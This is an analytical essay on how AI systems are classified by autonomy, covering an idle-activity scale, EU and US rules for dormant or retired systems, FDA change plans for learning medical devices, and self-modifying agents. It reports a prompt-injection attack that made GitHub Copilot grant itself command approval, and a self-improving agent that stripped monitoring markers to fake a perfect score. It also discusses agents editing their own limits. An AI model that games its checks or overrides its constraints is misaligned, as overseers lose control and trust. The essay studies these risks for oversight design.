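Most autonomy scales describe what an agent does during a task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) also scores what it does between tasks. The scale rates a system from 0 ("dormant") to 5 ("sovereign") on seven dimensions, including memory, use of its surroundings and forming goals. Each dimension gets one score for when a user is engaged with the system and another for when it is idle. Presgraves averages the two sets separately.

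To reach level 4 when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every trigger, including messages, schedules and outside events, and checks whether the system still acts. If an agent writes a news digest at seven every morning but stops when the tester deletes the schedule, it was following a rule, which is level 2. An agent that investigates whenever a server raises an alarm is at level 3, because it adapts to events but does nothing without them. A level 4 system stays active without any trigger, and its activity comes from its internal state.

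| System | Active score | Idle score | Main idle activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 | Scheduled runs |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 | Scheduled runs |
| Hermes | 2.43 | 1.86 | A nightly self-improvement cycle |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 | Overnight research and scheduled tasks |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 | Background indexing |
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 | Contacting people and publishing creative work |

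The first three are task agents. Presgraves attributes all of their idle work to schedules that users had set, and all of it would stop without those schedules. Claude Code's average score of 0.57 comes from two scores of 2 and five of 0.

The only system that passed was Airi, an AI companion. Presgraves built Airi and was also the only rater. He had used it for about eleven months but scored the other five systems mainly from public documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026. Nine days after scoring all six, he raised one of Airi's idle ratings from 3 to 4. He discloses all of this and invites others to repeat the scoring, but until someone does, Airi's result is weak evidence that any system acts on its own when idle.

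The result also depends on what counts as a trigger. A timer wakes Airi regularly, but Presgraves doesn't count a timer as a trigger if it only provides computing time and the system's internal state determines what happens next. He accepts that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's idle scores of 4, its average would fall to 2.14, not far above Hermes's.

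An agent with a low idle score can still be risky. One that deletes old files at two every morning only follows a schedule, but it could do far more damage than a companion that writes poems unprompted. The Idle-Gap Test is more useful than the scores. A company that believes an agent is switched off could remove the triggers it knows about and watch for a month. Any activity would reveal a trigger the company had missed, but the test wouldn't reveal a working key that nobody was using.

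### EU law treats a first start differently from a restart

The EU's AI Act has no category for dormant systems. Many of a provider's duties depend on two events, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current definitions of them. "Placing on the market" is the first time anyone makes a system available in the EU. "Putting into service" is supplying a system for first use to the organisation that will use it, or for the provider's own use. Switching a dormant system back on after a year is neither of these events.

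This matters most for systems that are older than the rules. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment are due to apply from 2 December 2027, and they cover a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, other units of the same type and model qualify for the same exemption.

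Suppose that in October 2027 a private hospital group buys a high-risk recruitment tool that scores nurses, but doesn't switch it on until March 2029. The requirements apparently wouldn't apply, because the provider placed the tool on the market before the deadline, even though it hadn't scored anyone by then. The same could be true for a second hospital that bought an identical copy in 2028. If the tool was intended for public authorities, its provider and users would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

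The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that customers already rely on. That is reasonable for a tool in daily use but much less so for one that nobody has started. The EU could limit the exemption to systems that were in use at the deadline, or require a review after a long period of disuse.

Restarting the tool probably isn't a "substantial modification", because it doesn't change the tool, but replacing its language model might be. Under the Act, this depends on whether the provider planned for the change in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements) and whether the change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A tool sold before the deadline may never have had such an assessment, so it is unclear how authorities would apply the first criterion.

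The Act doesn't cover development before a system reaches the market, so a model that a company has only tested and stored may fall outside it. If the company built the model into a system and began using it for its intended purpose, that would be a first use and could trigger the Act's duties. A recalled system could also remain in storage, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system and doesn't require deleting it.

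### Retired systems in US federal inventories

American federal agencies have a category for some inactive systems. Each year most of them must compile an inventory of their uses of AI, listing each as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory but that the agency has since stopped developing or using. The agency must report it as retired once and may then leave it out of later inventories.

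OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to keep retired uses in their inventories, and its form had a field for the retirement date, which the 2025 form lacks. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory. FedScoop puts the retired share at roughly 9%, or about 325 uses, which agencies may omit from their next inventories.

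"Retired" describes a use of a model, so the software may still be running. An agency could stop using a model to sort benefit claims but keep using it to summarise letters. The form has no question about whether the agency cancelled the credentials or kept a copy of the model, and its risk questions cover only fully deployed, high-impact uses.

A system that an agency has approved but nobody uses probably counts as "deployed", because the guidance treats a use as operational if it is "being actively authorized or utilized" to support the agency's work. This seems sensible because it keeps a system like the sales chatbot on the list while people can still start it.

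The inventory rules don't require a new review when an agency revives a retired use. The agency could restart the software in January and not report it until the end of the year. High-impact uses must meet separate risk-management requirements, but an ordinary use could return with no further check. The agency can't reuse the old identification number, and the form wouldn't link the revived use to its earlier entry, so it would look new. If OMB required that link and a reason for the retirement, a reader could at least check whether the agency had fixed the original problem before switching the system back on.

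## Medical devices that learn: approving changes in advance

A system that keeps learning while in use can also become different from the one a regulator reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker that wants to change it significantly usually has to apply again. This process is poorly suited to software that the maker improves by retraining it on data from new patients.

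### Three ways a device can change

One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue.

The software may be locked. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from 2019, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. If the feeding-tube checker is locked and flags an X-ray in January, it will flag the same X-ray in June.

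The maker can also update the checker in batches by collecting new X-rays, retraining the model, testing it and sending hospitals a new version. The same X-ray may then get a different result, but only after a release that someone at the company has approved.

A continuously learning checker would change while hospitals were using it, because software would retrain the model and install the new version without a person approving it. The checker could then give different answers for the same X-ray from week to week.

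Updates can be local as well as global. If the checker adapts to each hospital's patients, two hospitals with the same product may get different answers for the same X-ray.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The 2019 paper proposed a "predetermined change control plan". When a maker first applies to the FDA, it describes how it expects the device to change and how it will test each change. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make those changes without another review.

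Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA then issued detailed advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In the current version, from August 2025, the FDA still asks for the same three parts. The agency also intends to finalise guidance on plans for medical devices in general, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

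Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions. Makers would have assessed the risks themselves and decided how to handle them. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA refused in April 2026 and suggested change plans instead.

A change plan lets a company skip later reviews, but the FDA still checks the test method beforehand, and it has good reason to. In one category of radiology software, the FDA had first put on hold every application that it cleared over several years. Each time, the problems included the maker's performance tests or their results, and many of these makers already had a similar product on the market.

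### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new X-rays or supporting another X-ray machine. The maker must also state whether people or software will install each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it, and release the update to users. The maker must keep test images separate from training images and set the pass mark in advance. The images must be separate because a model can do well on images it has already seen and badly on new ones. If a new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the result and not release that version.

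The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and then of all the changes together. Retraining the checker on one hospital's X-rays and adding a new X-ray machine might each be harmless. But the retrained model could do worse on images from the new machine, and testing each change alone would not reveal this.

The maker first decides whether a change fits its plan, though it can ask the FDA. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under federal law, and the agency can seek to seize it or obtain an injunction.

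The FDA has turned much of this advice into binding rules for one type of device. Its *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) creates a legal class for software that takes measurements from medical images and has a change plan. The first such device was Caption Health's heart-imaging software, which the agency authorised in 2023. The label must disclose the plan, summarise current performance, describe the changes made so far and include a version history, so hospitals can find out whether software they bought has since changed.

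### The feeding-tube checker in numbers

The FDA's examples use letters in place of most figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the maker tests each version on 500 X-rays with misplaced tubes and measures sensitivity, the share of those tubes that the software finds. The plan allows retraining if the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (roughly, the range of true values that fit the test result) stays above a floor of 90%.

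| Version | Tubes found | Confidence interval | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 470 of 500 (94%) | 91.9–96.1% | Sell it after FDA clearance |
| First retraining | 480 of 500 (96%) | 94.3–97.7% | Release it under the plan |
| Second retraining | 455 of 500 (91%) | 88.5–93.5% | Record the failure and keep the previous version |
| New version that also detects collapsed lungs | 480 of 500 (96%) | 94.3–97.7% | Apply to the FDA again |

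The second retraining scored 91%, but with only 500 cases its true sensitivity could easily be below 90%. The last version is as good at finding misplaced tubes as the first retraining, but it still needs a new review because the plan covered only feeding tubes. The FDA reaches the same conclusion in its own example, even though the collapsed-lung function there is as accurate as the original function.

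A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't test it as planned. If the protocol requires three radiologists to agree on where each tube ended, but the company can find only one, the retrained model would probably need a new review even if it scored 96%. In the FDA's example about ventilator software, a maker has to apply again after replacing the planned reference standard, which is the method for deciding the right answer in each test case.

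Besides a minimum sensitivity, the plan needs a limit on false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would find all 500 tubes but be useless for sorting the queue. A version that found 465 tubes, or 93%, would meet the 90% minimum but still be worse than the original, so the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one. If the maker compared it only with the latest and allowed a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points.

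The law contains a similar safeguard for competitors. Most AI devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

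Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The maker also had to keep each patient's data from appearing in both the training and test sets, and to check that no subgroup of patients fared worse than before.

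### Few devices have plans, and perhaps none learns continuously

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had such a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be that a company has to know what it will want to change before it has seen the product in use.

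*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher count, with plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The two studies are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans dated from 2024, only 15 would be left for 2023 and 2025 together, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which used data up to April 2026, found 22 in radiology alone in 2025.

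Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent records. In the radiology study, the FDA's database and the public summaries conflicted for nine of the 34 devices with plans, and the researchers settled those cases by hand. The exact share is uncertain, but all three studies found that most AI devices have no plan. Use of plans seems to be growing in radiology, since 22 of those 34 devices received clearance in 2025.

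Continuous learning is rarer still. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were locked, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no public record of an authorised device that learns continuously. The FDA's category for imaging software with a change plan does include adaptive algorithms, while its category for ordinary automated radiology software excludes them, according to the agency's *Product Classification*. But a device can belong to the first category and still change only when its maker releases an update.

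The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that makers set firm limits on how far the software may change itself. Testing is probably a large obstacle. If a hospital saw one misplaced feeding tube a day, it would need more than sixteen months to collect 500 new cases. A checker that retrained itself every night would change hundreds of times before anyone could test it on a fresh set of that size. The maker could reuse the old test images, but after many rounds the software might become good at that particular set. Pooling cases from many hospitals would help, but not if each hospital's version learned separately.

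### Locked devices can get worse too

A locked algorithm stays the same while the patients and equipment around it change, so its accuracy can decline. Engineers call this drift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was raising too many false alarms after the pandemic changed the mix of patients, although nobody had changed the model. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The program was not an FDA-authorised device, but an authorised device could fail in the same way.

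There is little public evidence of how often authorised devices drift. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 of them and found that recalls were more likely when information about the supporting clinical studies was missing. This suggests that weak initial evidence is a warning sign, but devices are recalled for many reasons and the study did not measure drift. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices, according to the Congressional Research Service.

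The FDA disagreed with the claim in Harrison.ai's petition that radiologists would readily notice if a device's performance changed, and it gave a convincing example. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software is right. One doctor might see a few extra false alarms and have no way of knowing that the rate had doubled across the country.

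A change plan can help with drift, because the maker can commit to retraining when accuracy falls by a stated amount. The radiology study found neither such triggers nor continuous performance monitoring in the public summaries. The full plans may contain them, since companies can leave confidential details out of the summaries. But a hospital can't rely on a safeguard it doesn't know about, and publishing the trigger would reveal little about how the software works.

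### The European version

The EU's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers both locked and learning software. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains adaptiveness as self-learning that changes the system's behaviour during use.

Once a high-risk system is on the market, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

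The result for the checker would be much the same as in the United States. Planned retraining could go ahead, while detecting collapsed lungs would change the intended purpose and require a new assessment. The main difference is who approves the plan. An outside body assesses a high-risk medical device, but providers of most other high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own. A company whose software ranked nurses could therefore write and approve its own plan for future changes.

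### A learning device may only advise

A device's ability to learn is separate from its autonomy. One of the FDA's examples is an ultrasound assistant that adjusts the machine's settings by itself during a scan, which it would do even if its algorithm never changed. Another is software that recommends ventilator settings for a health worker to enter. It would still only make recommendations if it retrained itself every night.

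In their clinical scale, Liu and Liu mostly separate a system's level of autonomy from how far its scope can adapt.

But learning can make a device more autonomous. The plan for the feeding-tube checker in the FDA's 2019 paper included a second change. Once the software was accurate enough, it could alert nurses about the clearest cases at the same time as it moved the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. A nurse might then be at the bedside before any doctor had looked at the image. The software would have become autonomous in calling the nurse, without another FDA review at that point.

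The 2024 version of the example drops the nurses and has the maker add compatible X-ray machines instead. Under the 2022 law, planned changes must also keep a device within its intended use. This narrower approach seems right for changes like the one involving nurses, because a test on stored X-rays can show whether the software finds misplaced tubes, but not whether nurses will wait for the radiologist before pulling one out.

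Retraining can also give a device an ability that nobody planned. In another FDA example, a maker retrains an intensive-care alarm to detect more emergencies. The new model is no better at detecting them, but it can predict an emergency 15 minutes before it starts. The maker can't simply start selling the alarm as a predictor, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

Users' growing deference to the software is harder to catch with a plan. Suppose radiologists at first read every X-ray within an hour, including those the checker hasn't flagged. After two successful updates, they rarely find a tube that the checker missed, so the hospital lets unflagged X-rays wait until morning. The software now largely determines which patients wait overnight. It has gained autonomy even though the maker stayed within its plan and the hospital changed only its own routine. Utah's prescribing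 software similarly gains autonomy when physicians stop checking each prescription first.

There appears to be little direct evidence on whether updates make reviewers more deferential, though automation bias makes it plausible. The FDA asks makers to consider whether tests on stored data are enough or whether users need to take part. As with Utah's physicians, a maker could test for this deference by planting errors, in this case abnormal X-rays among the unflagged ones.

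## Agents that modify themselves

An AI agent can change parts of itself while it works, sometimes without anyone asking it to, whereas the maker of a medical device chooses each change and tests it before release. The agent might rewrite its instructions, save new memories, build a tool, edit the program that runs it or retrain its own model. An agent classified in January may therefore work quite differently by March.

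In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, the kind most likely to modify themselves. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They want developers to adopt their levels of autonomy widely, but they name no body that would assign the levels or enforce the limit.

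### Five levels, with the line below the top

The levels depend on how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The last column applies them to an invented online shop that uses AI to handle refunds.

| Type of system | What the model controls | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a customer's email for a clerk |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Sends the email to the refund queue or the complaints queue |
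| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Checks the order, asks for a photo and proposes a refund |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program that finds similar orders and refunds them all |

For the first four types, developers write every function the model can use. They can prevent some security breaches in advance, for example by leaving out any function that contacts third parties. A model that writes its own functions can create a breach its developers never considered.

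Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, product pages and industry surveys, then considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and truthfulness. They find that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. One reason is that errors accumulate. A simple processor that misreads an order number gives the clerk a bad summary, but a multi-step agent that makes the same mistake may refund the wrong customer, email her about it and close the real complaint.

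They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which greater autonomy makes an agent more helpful and, if the agent is accurate, more efficient. Their case is stronger if they mean that people can get most of these benefits from less autonomous systems. They also argue from published descriptions and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm.

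They defend semi-autonomous systems as a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on what the person actually does. Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible actions, but it does little to show that the line should be drawn at writing code, because those computers did not write any.

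### Objections to the line

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the views of people who support building fully autonomous AI. These supporters hope it could offset human error, help explain human intelligence or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Some also think that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. This reply is fairly convincing for climate change, because a research system can propose a new battery without being free to override its operators. It is weaker for human error, since whoever keeps control can also make mistakes.

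Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, gives a reason to draw the line elsewhere, although he was writing about AI research, not this paper. He argues that people needn't approve every task if they stay involved at enough points in the whole process. He sees the danger in AI systems improving AI systems in a closed loop without people, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. On this view, an agent that writes a thousand programs a day could be acceptable if people still decide what to build next and what to release.

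Researchers also disagree about what "fully autonomous" means. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reserve the term for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. The shop's agent would not qualify while it was only handling the refunds it was assigned. Lassiter and Bent wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. In the table by Mitchell and colleagues, however, any model that "creates & executes new code" is fully autonomous, and programmers use such agents every day.

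### Who sets the constraints?

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong date on invoices. The agent writes a short test, runs it, changes two lines and runs the test again. It has created and executed new code, so it belongs at the top of the table. But it may have worked in a single folder, with no internet access and a list of permitted commands. Under the definition in the paper's introduction, whether it was fully autonomous depends on what "beyond predefined constraints" means.

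Several people may have set those constraints. The agent's developer chose its tools, the programmer's employer may have blocked some commands, and the programmer decided which actions need her approval. The definition doesn't specify whose constraints count or how tight they must be. Even an employer's only rule, that code must be "useful to the business", would technically count as a predefined constraint.

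A more useful test is whether the agent can alter the constraint. If the list of permitted commands is in a folder the agent may edit, the agent can add commands to it. If the operating system blocks the internet and the agent doesn't have an administrator's password, it will stay offline no matter what it writes.

Agents have failed this test. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a prompt-injection attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The attack could make the assistant add a line to a settings file in the user's project, after which it could run commands without asking for approval. On the user-role levels, a user who had chosen to approve commands would have stopped being an approver partway through the job, without knowing it. Microsoft fixed the flaw the same month.

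Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to verify that agents "cannot override human-specified constraints". Whether an agent can override its constraints would be a better dividing line than whether it can write code, because a tester can check it. The tester could leave the settings file within the agent's reach, give the agent a task that the settings don't allow, and see what it does.

### What an agent can change about itself

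Some changes an agent makes to itself are easier to see than others, and only some affect its autonomy. Suppose the shop's refund agent starts as semi-autonomous because a clerk must approve any refund above £50.

| What changes | Example | Would a reviewer notice? | Does the earlier label hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | It saves a note that clerks always approve refunds for broken glass | Probably not, among thousands of notes | Usually, unless the agent treats the note as permission |
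| Instructions | It rewrites "ask a clerk above £50" as "ask a clerk if unsure" | Yes, if someone compares versions | No, if only the instruction enforced the limit |
| Tools | It writes a script that pays refunds in batches | Yes, if new tools need registration | No, if the script bypasses the clerk |
| Surrounding code | It deletes the step that waits for the clerk | Yes, if a person reviews code changes | No |
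| Trained parameters | It retrains its model on past refunds | Yes, but only tests would show the effect | Unknown until someone tests it again |

Changes to memory are the easiest to overlook because saving notes is part of the agent's normal work. For example, a shop's agent might save a note about broken glass and later pay an £80 refund without asking because of that note. The note would then have worked as an instruction, even though it looks like a fact about the shop. A reviewer who checked only the official instructions would find them unchanged.

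When an agent changes its trained parameters, the new model file is easy to detect, but a reviewer can't read millions of changed numbers and see that the agent has become, for example, more generous. Such changes are less common outside laboratories because most companies rent their models and don't let agents retrain them.

Which system enforces the limit matters more than which part changes. If the payment system blocks any refund above £50 without a clerk's password, and the agent can't obtain the password or edit that system, the limit holds after all five changes. The agent could still split an £80 refund into two of £40, so the payment system would also need to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order.

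### Two experiments with self-improvement

Jenny Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. It began with a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive and gave it a record of a failed task. That agent proposed and made a change to its own code. The system then tested the new version on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still worked.

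The original agent solved 20% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better ways to view and edit files and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. Later models scored far higher on SWE-bench without this procedure, so the gain matters more than the final score.

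When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so that improved agents never edited themselves, the score reached 39%. Most of the gain therefore came from repeatedly modifying and testing an agent, but letting better agents make the changes appears to have helped too.

The agents could not change the language model's parameters, the tests, or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. They ran in isolated environments with time limits. By the table from Mitchell and colleagues, the agent was fully autonomous in both round 0 and round 80, so its label would not have reflected any of the improvement.

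One agent interfered with its own evaluation. The researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, so they used special markers in the output to detect false reports. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. They could catch this because they had kept a record of every change. The case suggests that telling an agent to leave a monitor alone is a much weaker safeguard than putting the monitor out of its reach.

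*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2025) tested changes to trained parameters instead. A model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and was then trained further on them. It answered questions about the passage without seeing it again. It got 32.7% right before any training on the passage and 39.7% after training on its first notes. The researchers then rewarded it for writing notes that led to better answers, and its score rose to 47%.

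The model had no control over the training procedure, the choice of passages or the questions. As it learned one passage after another, it gradually got worse at the earlier ones. This is a problem for any label based on past tests, because an agent that learns a new refund policy might forget a safety rule it followed perfectly during its review.

### AI research as a separate threshold

An AI system can also help build a different, more capable system. Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement" in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to train its next model, the Claude that wrote the code hasn't modified itself, although the company's products have improved.

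Developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with this second process. They cover how much a model speeds up AI research, and whether it can edit itself matters only indirectly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement separately from biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, while Presgraves notes that it leaves long-range autonomy as a research category. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would need stronger security at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

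Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that accelerate AI research because their misuse could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model crosses the acceleration threshold if its use has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It crosses the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

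By late 2026 these thresholds no longer look remote. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision as of August, up from 1% five months earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio says that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

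That estimate is close to Google DeepMind's example of a doubling, but METR studied another company and used a later baseline. Narayanan also warns against treating delegated tasks as proof of faster progress. He notes that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would slow the whole process.

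The companies assess their own models against these thresholds, so the party that assigns the label again bears its burden. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a stricter rule in 2024, under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful. Until someone does, nominal oversight might satisfy the rule.

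### The proposed American ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it later that month. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules. Congress has not passed it.

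*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. This wording suits self-modifying agents better than a label fixed at release, because it already covers a system one easy change away from the threshold. It also makes it harder for a developer to show that a capable model is safely outside the ban.

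Bernie Sanders' superintelligence bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which the bill describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill doesn't use an agent's ability to edit itself as a criterion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the text, without a definition.

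Reason objects that this wording covers AI already in use. The sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason accepts that people could dispute whether research has "greatly" accelerated, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

The sponsors could reply that automating "the process" means automating all of it, which no company has reported doing. That reading is possible, but their own press release makes it harder to defend. A developer who relied on it would also be taking a serious risk, because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The objection seems right about the drafting. A definition based on Narayanan's closed loop would be narrower, though lawmakers would still have to specify how much human involvement keeps a loop open.

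Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress. Such a bill might address part of the criticism from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but considers a permanent, unilateral ban excessive.

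### Keeping a label current

The most direct way to keep a label accurate is to reclassify the agent after every change. This works for new tools and edits to the surrounding code, which may happen a few times a month. Reviewing every change to memory would take too long. If the refund agent saved 40 notes a day and each took five minutes to review, the reviews would take more than three hours a day. Hermes, the agent with a nightly self-improvement cycle, could need 365 reviews a year.

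A company could reduce the number of reviews by approving a range of changes in advance, as makers of medical devices can. For example, the agent might be allowed to reword its emails but not to change when it consults a clerk. This works only if software outside the agent's control records every change and blocks any outside the approved range.

An expiry date is cheaper and easier to enforce. If the label lapsed every 90 days, the shop would need about four reviews a year and could plan for them. But a change made at a random point in that period would wait an average of 45 days for review, and an agent can pay a lot of refunds in that time. The shop would also pay to review agents that hadn't changed.

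Continuous monitoring can find changes that nobody recorded. Engin and Hand give the example of a recommendation algorithm that starts as low-risk and gradually becomes riskier as its training data changes, without any event that would trigger a new classification. The shop could track the share of refunds that the agent pays without a clerk. If the share rose from 60% to 85%, someone would investigate, whether the cause was a new note, a rewritten instruction or a retrained model.

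Monitoring costs the most to set up, and somebody has to respond to the alerts. The share might also rise because customers returned many cheap Christmas presents in January. Engin and Hand compare the problem to a trade-off in statistics, where a model that is too rigid misses real patterns and one that is too sensitive reacts to noise.

A large company should probably review every change to permissions, tools and code, and monitor the effects of memory. A small shop with one refund agent doesn't have the staff for that, so it would do better with a short expiry date and a £50 limit in a payment system that the agent can't edit.
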